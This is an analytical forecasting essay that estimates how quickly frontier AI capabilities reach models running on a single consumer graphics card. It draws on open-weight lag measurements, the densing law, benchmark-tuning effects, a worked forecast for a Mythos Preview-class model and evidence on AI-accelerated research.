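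Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* extends the argument to agents, using a chart from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. Ord divided the cost of each task by the time a human engineer would need for it. On the longest tasks it could complete with a 50% success rate, OpenAI's o3 cost $350 per human hour, compared with $120 for the engineer. xAI's Grok 4 cost $0.40 per human hour at its most economical task length. Ord cautions that METR estimated the OpenAI prices from those of an older model. The method probably also overstates costs, because it uses the budget needed to reach a model's full range, and most tasks within that range cost less.

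The two positions are compatible in a forecast of when an ability will become cheap. If a new ability needs output 30 times longer than users can afford, and costs fall by 5× to 10× a year, it becomes affordable after about 1.5 to 2 years, so inference costs delay its spread but don't prevent it.

It is still unclear whether they will also slow progress at the frontier. In *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, Epoch AI reports that the top score on its general index has risen steadily by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. But Ord wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026) that an appreciable slowdown was more likely from 2027 onward than in 2026, and that benchmarks that ignore cost might not show it.

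### What a seller's price leaves out

Sellers serve many users at once, which someone running a model alone cannot do. To generate one token with a dense 30-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, an RTX 5090 spends about 14 times as long reading the parameters as doing the arithmetic. If 14 users' requests share each reading, the two take about the same time. With short contexts, the card can then generate up to 14 times as many tokens per second as it could for one user, at nearly the same cost. Sellers also keep their chips busy for much more of the day than a single user would.

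Suppose someone buys the card for $6,500, keeps it for three years and runs Muse Glimmer at 75 tokens per second. The cost per million tokens, leaving out the rest of the computer, is:

| Use | Card | Electricity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day and night | $0.92 | $0.28 | $1.20 |
| One hour a day | $22.00 | $0.28 | $22.28 |

(The electricity figure assumes half a kilowatt at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.)

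By comparison, Willison (2026) gives a price of $0.27 per million output tokens for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731, which has 304 billion parameters, about ten times as many as Muse Glimmer. Despite its low price, the model is hard to run at home, because its 167 GB file would need six RTX 5090s, at a total cost of about $39,000.

Someone who already owns a suitable graphics card pays only for electricity, so cost is hardly an obstacle once a good enough model fits in the card's memory. In August 2026, Willison reported in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that this open-weight model had matched GPT-5.6 Luna and come within a point of GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, Qwen needs about 14 GB and GLM about 377 GB. The two models would look almost identical in a price series at fixed performance, even though GLM needs about 28 times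 as much memory and only Qwen runs on a single gaming card.

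## Measuring the delay between the frontier and consumer hardware

On public benchmarks, models that fit on a single gaming card match frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The delay is probably longer on private tests and long tasks, but far fewer people have measured it there.

The consumer delay is the time between a frontier model first showing an ability and a model on consumer hardware matching it. It consists of the wait for a matching open-weight model of any size, then the wait for one small enough to run on consumer hardware. The first wait depends on how quickly rival developers catch up and whether they publish their weights, and the second depends on how quickly the model size needed for that ability falls.

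OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, had similar overall abilities. Qwen3.8 27B came within a point of GLM-5.2 on Artificial Analysis' index, and Popular AI's *Qwen3.8-27B requirements* (2026) dates its release to 14 August. GLM-5.2 therefore followed GPT-5.2 by about six months, and Qwen3.8 27B followed about two months later, for a total delay of about eight months. This total is rough because the two comparisons use different tests.

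### From the frontier to the best open-weight model

The usual method is to look back from each new open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well to when the open model's weights became public. The scores come from an Artificial Analysis index that puts old and new models on a common scale. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. By 3 December no open-weight model had done better, so the gap had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

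The gap on release day is the shortest delay for any ability, so it understates the average delay. Suppose the frontier rises steadily and a new open-weight model comes out every three months, each three months behind the frontier on its release day. The new model's most advanced abilities first appeared at the frontier three months earlier. Abilities just beyond the previous open-weight model appeared there almost six months earlier, so the average delay is about four and a half months.

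The result also depends on which dates the forecaster counts. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that Moonshot was already selling access to the model on 23 October. Counting from that day would shorten the gap to 52 days, but nobody could run the model unmonitored until the weights came out. Counting from a closed model's public release also understates the time since a company first had the ability. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, notes that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release by OpenAI.

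Other general measures give slightly longer gaps. Epoch AI found that the gap on its index has averaged four months since January 2026, up from three months in its previous measurement. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates for open models, estimated a gap of 4.4 months from METR's task-length data, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

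Epoch AI also expresses the four-month gap as 8 index points. At the frontier's average gain of 14 points a year, 8 points would take about seven months. The mismatch probably arises because the frontier moves in jumps, so a forecaster should measure the months directly instead of converting them from points.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) found a longer gap in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores in *The Epoch Brief* and warn that some of them come from only a few tests. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 points, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162).

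Epoch AI's figure differs from Raschka's three months partly because Epoch AI made its comparison before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. Comparing the same open-weight model on several tests removes this effect. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) provides most of the data for such a comparison. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks. Attacking one of these networks takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds results from three newer networks with stronger defences.

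| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model it matched | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 months | Raschka |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Long cyberattacks | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | AISI |
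| GLM-5.2 | Long cyberattack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Long cyberattack | None (below Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Over 7 months | AISI |

CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than overall, so the gap isn't always longer in cybersecurity. The length of the task seems to matter more. Both models that AISI tested on short and long tasks were further behind on the long ones. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks to test on. AISI also can't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they couldn't sustain a long plan.

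Cloutier and colleagues argue that the gap moves in cycles, widening when a leading company discovers something and closing as rivals work out the method and copy it. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open-weight models took to match an early leader in each. In the reasoning era, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, this took 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

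From this they conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. But the conclusion rests on only three eras, the researchers chose the models and benchmarks by judgement, and a fall from 8.5 months to six is much less than a halving. Raschka's gaps on release day show no steady decline. They were 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, and 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro in 2026.

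Dborin's *Prediction* extrapolated a narrowing gap to forecast that an open-weight model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on that date. A starting estimate of three to seven months, with no trend, fits the evidence better.

### From the frontier to a single gaming card

The best open-weight models are far too big for a small machine. 송 (2026) reports in *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴* that Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 1.4 TB, enough to fill the memory of 44 RTX 5090s.

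In August 2025, Epoch AI measured the whole delay between the best closed models and models that fit on one gaming card. It first calculated the largest model each card could hold. On the RTX 5090, 40 billion parameters at 0.54 bytes each take 20.1 GiB, a cache for 8,000 tokens takes 6.6 GiB, and overhead takes 2 GiB. The total, 28.7 GiB, just fits in the card's 29.8 GiB. The older RTX 4090, with 24 GB, could hold at most 28 billion parameters.

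Epoch AI then collected scores for open-weight models within these limits and for the best models of any kind. It fitted a straight line to the best scores in each group over time and took the average distance between the lines.

| Measure | Average delay |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 7.4 months |
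| LM Arena (users' votes between two answers) | 12.4 months |

Comparisons of individual models give similar results. EXAONE 4.0 32B, from South Korea's LG AI Research, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024, seven months earlier.

The longest delay is on LM Arena, where the questions come from users instead of a fixed list. Small models were catching up, gaining 125 rating points a year compared with 80 for the frontier. This trend can't continue indefinitely, because the best model in the world would eventually be one that fits on a gaming graphics card, and a developer who could make such a good small model could probably make a better large one.

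The size limit depends heavily on the cache. Epoch AI notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens of output, which would raise the cache to 15 GiB and, by the same calculation, lower the limit to about 25 billion parameters. But with a cache as compact as Muse Glimmer's, the card could hold about 50 billion parameters along with the 20,000 tokens.

Epoch AI has not published an update to the study. Qwen3.8 27B came eight months after GPT-5.2, which suggests that the range of 6 to 12 months still held in August 2026, at least for benchmark scores. An informal estimate from July 2026, which used a stricter standard for calling two models comparable, put the delay at about 25 months.

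How a study defines "fits" can change the measured delay as much as any improvement in models. Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026) describes a test in which a 748-billion-parameter model ran on one RTX 4090 because the computer also had a large amount of main memory. If "one gaming card" allows any amount of main memory, some of the largest open-weight models qualify on the day they are released. Epoch AI's study instead requires the whole model to fit in the card's own memory.

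### Two years of progress on a 128 GB laptop

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* holds the hardware almost constant. The most expensive MacBook Pro had 128 GB of memory throughout the period, and its memory bandwidth rose by about half. At each of five dates, the author looked at the open-weight models that fit in memory and ran at 5 tokens per second or faster, and picked the one with the highest score on the Artificial Analysis index.

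| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 16 |
| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 14 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120B | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47 |

The March 2025 row does not follow the author's rule, because Qwen 2.5 72B was still available and scored higher. Most of the progress came in two jumps. The first followed the release of gpt-oss-120B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token. The second came in April 2026, when DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.6 27B came out within two days of each other.

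The author describes the rise from 10 to 47 as a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months. But twice the score doesn't mean twice the ability, and the trend soon becomes impossible. Another year at that rate would bring the score to 102, above the index's maximum of 100. (The article itself gives 75, which doesn't follow from its own doubling time.)

The series is more useful for comparing memory sizes. In May 2026, Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 and took up 15 GB at 4 bits, while DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 47 and took up 80.8 GB. These scores come from full-precision versions, so the one-point lead may disappear on a real laptop. By the series' estimate, 4-bit versions of dense models would lose 1 to 3 points, and DeepSeek's mostly 2-bit version would lose slightly more. A 128 GB laptop therefore had little advantage over a 32 GB graphics card on this index at that time. At the series' average gain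 of 1.5 points a month, a loss of 1 to 3 points lengthens the delay by up to two months.

### The densing law

A third approach tracks how many parameters a given score requires. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), by researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing, defines a model's capability density as

> Density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score ÷ actual parameters

A 4-billion-parameter model that performs as well as an 8-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. The researchers fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the highest density at each date:

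> ln(highest density) = A × time + B

*Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) used 29 open-weight base models and found that density doubled about every 3.3 months, close to the 3.5 months that Li cites. At these rates, the number of parameters needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of 11 to 12 a year, so a score that takes 70 billion parameters now would take about 6 billion a year later.

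The law describes the densest models at each date, and its predictions can be far off for a particular pair of models. Qwen3.8 27B has about 28 times fewer parameters than GLM-5.2, a reduction that should take 16 months at a doubling time of 3.3 months but took only two. A much smaller model than GLM-5.2 could probably have reached its score in June. Forecasters who apply the law starting from a large mixture-of-experts model may therefore overestimate the delay.

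The error goes the other way for knowledge, because Li found no clear fall in the parameters needed to store facts. The researchers acknowledge that density is a relative measure and only as good as the benchmarks behind it. If small models have learned to do well on those benchmarks in particular, the law overstates how fast the model size needed for useful ability is shrinking.

### Why benchmarks make the delay look too short

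Epoch AI warns that developers of small open-weight models are more likely to optimise them for specific benchmarks, so the real delay may be somewhat longer. Cloutier and colleagues explain that a developer can optimise a model for a public benchmark without using the test questions themselves, by building practice tasks that closely mimic the test and rewarding the model for solving them.

*How far behind are open models?* roughly estimates the size of the effect by comparing 9 public benchmarks with 8 private ones, whose questions outsiders can't see. Open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind the frontier on the public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. Tuning to the public tests may not explain all four extra months, since the private tests may also differ in difficulty or subject. The study covers open-weight models of all sizes, and the difference could be larger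 for small ones.

The measured delay can differ by several months depending on the test. In Epoch AI's data, Tencent's Hunyuan 4B scored 61% on GPQA Diamond in August 2025, 11 months after a closed model first passed that level. It also scored 52% on MMLU-Pro, a level that a closed model had passed 17 months earlier. One possible reason for the difference is tuning. Another is that MMLU-Pro tests more knowledge, which a 4-billion-parameter model has little room to store.

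Old tests make the delay look shorter because scores on them are already high, which leaves the best models little room to pull ahead. In August 2025, GPT-5 led EXAONE 4.0 32B by only 5 points on MMLU-Pro, 87 to 82. On the Artificial Analysis index, which included harder tests, it led by 18 points, 69 to 51.

Most benchmarks also consist of short questions, whereas many threats involve long tasks. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI gave models 11 tasks from its staff's work, open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks that the best closed models handled fairly well. Cloutier and colleagues prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 scores higher on their own set of benchmarks.

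*Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* (Ellis, 2026) describes running Qwen models with 27 and 35 billion parameters at a small software company. The graphics card paid for itself within three months, but Ellis could not leave the models unsupervised because they got stuck in endless loops and made things up, most often when quantised to fit a consumer card. This is one company's experience, but it fits the finding by Jang and colleagues that quantisation can nearly double an agent's failed tool calls while hardly changing its score.

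A reasonable estimate of the delay for a 32 GB card is 6 to 12 months, measured by scores on public benchmarks. For dependable work on long tasks, adding the four-month difference between private and public tests gives 10 to 16 months, with the 25-month estimate as a plausible upper value. This wider range is a judgement, because nobody has published a systematic measurement for small models on long tasks.

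### How to check a claimed delay

The best check is to test the small model and the older closed model on questions that neither developer could have seen. Suppose both score 70% on a public benchmark, but on new questions of the same kind the small model scores 56% and the closed model 68%. In Epoch AI's data, the best score on GPQA Diamond rose by about 2 points a month, so on a similar test this 12-point gap would add about six months to the delay.

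Small differences need more care because the standard error of a GPQA Diamond score is about 3 points, which is equivalent to a month and a half at the same rate. The delay also depends on the threshold used. A reader of *How far behind are open models?* calculated that the same result would put DeepSeek V4-Pro five months behind with one threshold and eight to nine months behind with another. A forecaster should therefore calculate the delay at several scores and report the range.

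Repeated trials show whether a model is reliable or occasionally lucky. If a small model solves a task in 60% of attempts and a frontier model in 95%, the results are:

| Requirement | Small model | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| One success in five attempts | 99% | Almost 100% |
| Five successes in five attempts | 8% | 77% |

The small model has caught up on the measure in the first row but is far behind on the one in the second. The first applies to an attacker who can retry without penalty, such as someone looking for a flaw in a program on their own computer. The second better describes an agent that must get five consecutive steps right inside someone else's network.

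Finally, the test should use the same quantised file, context length and machine as the forecast, with real tools and tasks that take hours. The set-up should also be tuned for the small model. AISI believes that its results slightly understate what open-weight models can do, because it didn't tune its set-up for them. An attacker can do this tuning, and can also train the model further on one narrow skill. The delay for that skill may then be shorter than any general test suggests.

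### What could lengthen the delay

If developers stopped publishing weights, the open-weight gap would grow by a day each day, as it did in the 29 days after Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out. People could still bring the abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro and other published models to small machines by distilling those models into smaller ones. Abilities that no published model has would reach consumer hardware only if someone stole a model, trained and released a new one, or resumed publishing. Forecasters should therefore first check whether any open-weight model already has the ability they are forecasting.

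Restrictions on distilling from closed models would mainly lengthen the wait for a large open-weight model. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected GLM-5.2 of being an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8". Its developer, Z.ai, did not respond to a request for comment. If the suspicion is right, open-weight models caught up recently in part through access that closed developers could try to cut off. Closed developers could do little to prevent the later distillation of a large open-weight model into a small one, because anyone can do that on their own machines.

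Closed developers may also find advantages that are hard to copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, suggests that they could pull ahead by training models directly on feedback from their many users. According to a summary by 4o4-ai, Lambert was surprised that closed developers' larger computing budgets had not already widened the gap with open models. Lambert also considers closed models more robust than open ones with similar scores, so the gap may have widened in ways that benchmarks miss.

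## Putting the steps together: a worked forecast

A model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview will probably run on a single 32 GB graphics card by about May 2028. The chance is roughly 10% by May 2027 and 90% by the end of 2030. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how fast models of a given ability will shrink.

### Fixing the target

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but has not published its size, so the target has to come from test scores. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that the model could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's existing tasks can measure. This figure is the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

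The model's score on Epoch AI's general index is uncertain for a similar reason. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of how Anthropic uses that index, notes that most benchmarks are below Mythos Preview's level. A model that answers almost every question correctly could be slightly above the test's level or far above it.

The question is then:

> When will the public be able to download a model that runs at at least 10 tokens per second on one graphics card with 32 GB of memory and, in that form, matches Claude Mythos Preview on a general index and has a METR time horizon of at least 16 hours?

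The context cache and overhead might take 7 GB of the card's memory. The remaining 25 GB can hold 50 billion parameters at 4 bits each. Even if an RTX 5090 had to read all 25 GB for every token, its bandwidth would allow up to 72 tokens per second, so the constraint is memory capacity rather than speed.

### Method one: extrapolating from size

Suppose that Mythos Preview has a trillion parameters. This is a guess, chosen because it is a round number within the range of large open-weight models. At 4 bits, the parameters take up 500 GB, so the size must fall by a factor of 20:

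> Years = ln(500 ÷ 25) ÷ ln(yearly factor)

| Size falls by | Reason to consider this rate | Years | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× a year | Slightly slower than the densing law | 1.3 | July 2027 |
| 3× a year | Half of a tenfold yearly fall in training compute, on a logarithmic scale | 2.7 | December 2028 |
| 2× a year | Slightly faster than the highest rate that fits Li's data on factual knowledge | 4.3 | August 2030 |

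The 3× rate comes from the fact that training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens. If compute falls tenfold and the reduction is split equally between parameters and tokens, each falls by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Developers can shrink a model faster than this by training it on more text.

File sizes suggest a rate between 3× and 10× a year. In *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 33 on the Artificial Analysis index and takes up 63 GB. By May 2026, Gemma 4 31B scored 39 with a 17 GB file. The file was 3.7 times smaller after nine months, which is a rate of 5.7× a year, and the score was somewhat higher. But this is only one pair of models, and the scores come from full-precision versions.

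### Method two: adding the observed delay

The second method ignores size and adds the consumer delay to the release date.

| Evidence | Delay | Date for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark scores | 6 to 12 months | October 2026 to April 2027 |
| Dependable work on long tasks | 10 to 16 months | February to August 2027 |
| A GPT-4-class model on a laptop | 21 months | January 2028 |
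| Informal estimate with a stricter standard | 25 months | May 2028 |

The third row comes from *I can now run a GPT-4 class model on my laptop* (Willison, 2024). Willison ran Llama 3.3 70B on a 64 GB MacBook 21 months after GPT-4's release. In March 2023, almost three years after GPT-3 appeared, the same laptop had run a model that felt like GPT-3. Willison judged both models by using them, and the laptop had twice the memory of the card in this forecast. Still, the delay was much longer than the 6 to 12 months estimated from benchmarks.

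The earliest date in the table has already passed. Qwen3.8 27B, the strongest small model in the previous section's comparisons, came out in August and matched only models from around December 2025.

### Why the two methods disagree

The delay implies a yearly rate of shrinking. If a 20-fold reduction takes 8 months, size falls by a factor of 20^(12 ÷ 8), or about 89, each year. A delay of 16 months implies 9.5× a year, and 25 months implies 4.2×. No study has measured a rate close to 89×, so an 8-month delay is hard to reconcile with a trillion-parameter starting point.

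One explanation is that small models match frontier models on public tests without being as capable, which would make the delay method too optimistic. Mythos Preview may also be larger than the frontier models used to measure past delays.

The size method can be too pessimistic because it assumes that the first model with an ability was about as small as anyone could have made it. GLM-5.2 clearly wasn't, since a model 28 times smaller nearly matched its score two months later. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matches Claude models released after Mythos Preview on some tests, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Starting from that size in November 2026, the method gives mid-2030 if the required size falls 3× a year, but a much smaller model with the same abilities might already have been possible.

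### Turning two answers into one forecast

Neither method has a long enough record to be trusted much more than the other, so the forecast gives them equal weight. For the size method, the 10%, 50% and 90% dates are the three dates in the table. For the delay method, reasonable choices are April 2027, October 2027 and October 2028. The middle date is slightly later than the 10-to-16-month range implies because 16-hour tasks are harder than most of the tasks the range is based on.

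| By the end of | Delay method | Size method | Average | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | 30% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| December 2027 | 60% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| December 2028 | 90% | 50% | 70% | 65% |
| December 2030 | 99% | 92% | 95% | 90% |

The probabilities between the chosen dates come from straight-line interpolation, and most are rounded to the nearest 10%. The last column subtracts about a twentieth for the chance that nobody publishes such a model. This deduction is small because Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights are already public, so developers could distil it even if no stronger model followed.

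If a match required only the same public benchmark scores, the forecast would be almost a year earlier, with perhaps an even chance by mid-2027.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input of the size method at a time, starting from the central case of 2.7 years.

| Input | Values tried | Years after April 2026 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in size | 10× to 2× | 1.3 to 4.3 | 3.0 |
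| Size of Mythos Preview | 300 billion to 3 trillion parameters | 1.6 to 3.7 | 2.1 |
| Bits per parameter on the card | 1.7 to 5.2 | 2.0 to 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Memory left for parameters | 28 to 20 GB | 2.6 to 2.9 | 0.3 |

A forecaster should therefore spend most of their time estimating the rate. The unknown size matters less because, at 3× a year, a model three times as large takes only one more year to shrink to the same size. Using 1.7 bits per parameter instead of 4 saves about nine months, but prism-ml's three-value model lost almost 5 points on its tests, which could offset part of that saving.

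### Other people's forecasts

In a conference talk, *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) predicted that a model equivalent to GLM-5.2 would run on one RTX 5090 within about 18 months, by late 2027. Osman called this conservative and cited the densing law, which supports that description. GLM-5.2's 744 billion parameters take up 372 GB at 4 bits, so an equivalent model must be 15 times smaller to fit on the card. That would take about 14 months if the required size halves every 3.5 months.

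On one index, the prediction came true more than a year early, when Qwen3.8 27B came within a point of GLM-5.2. But Osman named no test, so someone with a stricter idea of "equivalent" could say it has not come true yet. Osman also says that an earlier prediction, that a model as good as Claude Opus 4.5 would run on a single workstation card, came true within about three months, but again names no test.

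Yuchen Jin made a prediction closer to the one here in an August 2026 post, reproduced in traeai (2026). Jin expects that by the end of 2027 a gaming PC will run, at "decent speed", a model in the class of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released publicly in June 2026. Jin's evidence is that in 2024 a PC with an RTX 4090 ran Llama 3 70B at about 2 tokens per second, while in 2026 one with an RTX 5090 ran the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Flash at about 24.

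DeepSeek V4 Flash needs about 142 GB at 4 bits, so most of it must have been in the PC's main memory. Jin's target is therefore easier to reach than fitting a model on the card. If 160 GB were available and Fable 5 had a trillion parameters, the size would need to fall by only a factor of 3, which takes about a year at the central rate. Jin's date allows 18 months, so it looks reasonable for that target.

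In a reply on the same page, a user named Hesam suggested that open models as capable as Mythos would run on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, by 2027. This may have been partly a joke. The largest Raspberry Pi has 16 GB of memory and reads about 17 GB per second from it, so even if a 12 GB dense model were good enough, it would generate at most 1.4 tokens per second.

### If AI speeds up AI research

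All these rates come from a period when people did most of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives evidence that this is changing. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

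Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a main measurement of a 1.9× speed-up (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) on Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index. Other analyses of the data gave 1.1× to 2.9×. Including models from all developers gave 1.4×, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks. METR judges overall that the speed-up could be anywhere from about 1.3× to 3×.

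Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current speed-up, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

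In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates how much faster methods must improve to double the overall rate of progress. Because progress also comes from larger training runs, methods would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast if nothing else sped up. Cotra uses 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.

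Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, progress depends on the square root of each, so making progress 2 to 3 times faster without more computing power requires labour to speed up 4 to 9 times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's estimate to about 10 times. Anthropic's employees informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. The agreement is weak evidence, since both figures are rough and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

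Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), by contrast, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company, although AI has automated some parts of the process. Both companies could be right about themselves. If so, it would be a mistake to apply Anthropic's speed-up to the whole industry.

When progress speeds up, the yearly factor is raised to the power of the speed-up. For example, if size falls by 3× a year and progress doubles in speed, size then falls by 3², or 9×, a year. By December 2026, about 2.1 of the size method's 2.7 years remained. Progress at 1.4 times the old speed would cut this to 1.5 years, ending around June 2028. Progress at twice the old speed would cut it to one year, ending around December 2027.

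Those dates depend on the speed-up reaching people who publish small models. Anthropic doesn't publish its weights, so its faster progress matters here only if open developers learn its methods, distil its models or use AI equally well in their own research. Applying the full speed-up to the delay method would also count part of it twice, because delays measured in 2026 already include some of its effects.

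Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. If the speed-up keeps growing, Cotra's naive extrapolation puts AI far beyond human ability within a year, and this forecast would be much too slow. That possibility is one reason to keep a 20% chance by June 2027, though the size method alone gives 10%.

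### If a different kind of AI needs far less computation

Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that the whole trend could become irrelevant. His central claim is that language models lack a fairly simple core of intelligence that the human brain has. The brain's learning method must be compact enough for our genes to specify, and the same design has learned farming, science and rocket building without modification. Someone may therefore discover a learning method that needs much less computation than today's models.

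Byrnes guesses that AI with human-level ability and speed would need about one gaming graphics card, even for training, and that training it would take a thousandth of the computation used to train language models in 2022. Google's 2022 model PaLM had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, which took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token. One card running at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would do a thousandth of that in about ten months.

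Joe Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, gives a way to check this. One of its methods counts signals between brain cells:

> 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections × 0.1 to 1 signals per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per signal = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10%. A gaming card that sustains 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would be ten times too slow by the middle estimate of 10¹⁵, but fast enough by the lowest estimates.

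Training is a bigger problem for the claim. Thirty years of experience at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second comes to about 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take the card 300 years. Byrnes's guess is therefore right only if the brain does much less computation than Carlsmith's middle estimate, or a machine can learn from much less experience than a person has. Memory is also a problem, because storing one bit for each of 10¹⁴ connections would take 12.5 TB, the memory of about 390 cards, although a different design might not need to store every connection.

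A common objection is that companies would pay so much for such a method that someone would already have found it. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare, but points out that some simple ideas, such as wheels on suitcases, came late. Byrnes also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that was still unsolved at the time of writing despite a $1 million prize.

*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2*, an essay on the same dispute, argues that brains are already close to an efficient design and that intelligence needs computation in predictable amounts. One reader objected that the same reasoning would seem to rule out the large gap in ability between humans and chimpanzees. Another expected better software to bring a 10- to 1,000-fold gain before slow changes to hardware became necessary. The 20-fold reduction in the worked example falls within even this more moderate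 estimate.

Byrnes estimated that the new kind of AI would arrive between 2030 and 2050. On that timeline, it adds at most a percentage point or two to the chances before 2029, but it matters much more to forecasts for the 2030s.

### What could slow the trend

The most likely obstacle is factual knowledge. By Li's fit, a 50-billion-parameter model scores about 21 points lower than a trillion-parameter one on questions about obscure facts. Better training would close that gap in about 13 years at Li's central estimate, or about five years at the top of the confidence interval. If the smaller model had to match Mythos Preview's memory for facts without retrieval, the forecast would move to 2031 or later. The forecast gives this obstacle only partial weight because a general index consists mostly of other tasks and an agent can look facts up.

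Like the gains from quantisation, past gains from keeping chips busier have a natural limit. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that a chip cannot be busy more than 100% of the time.

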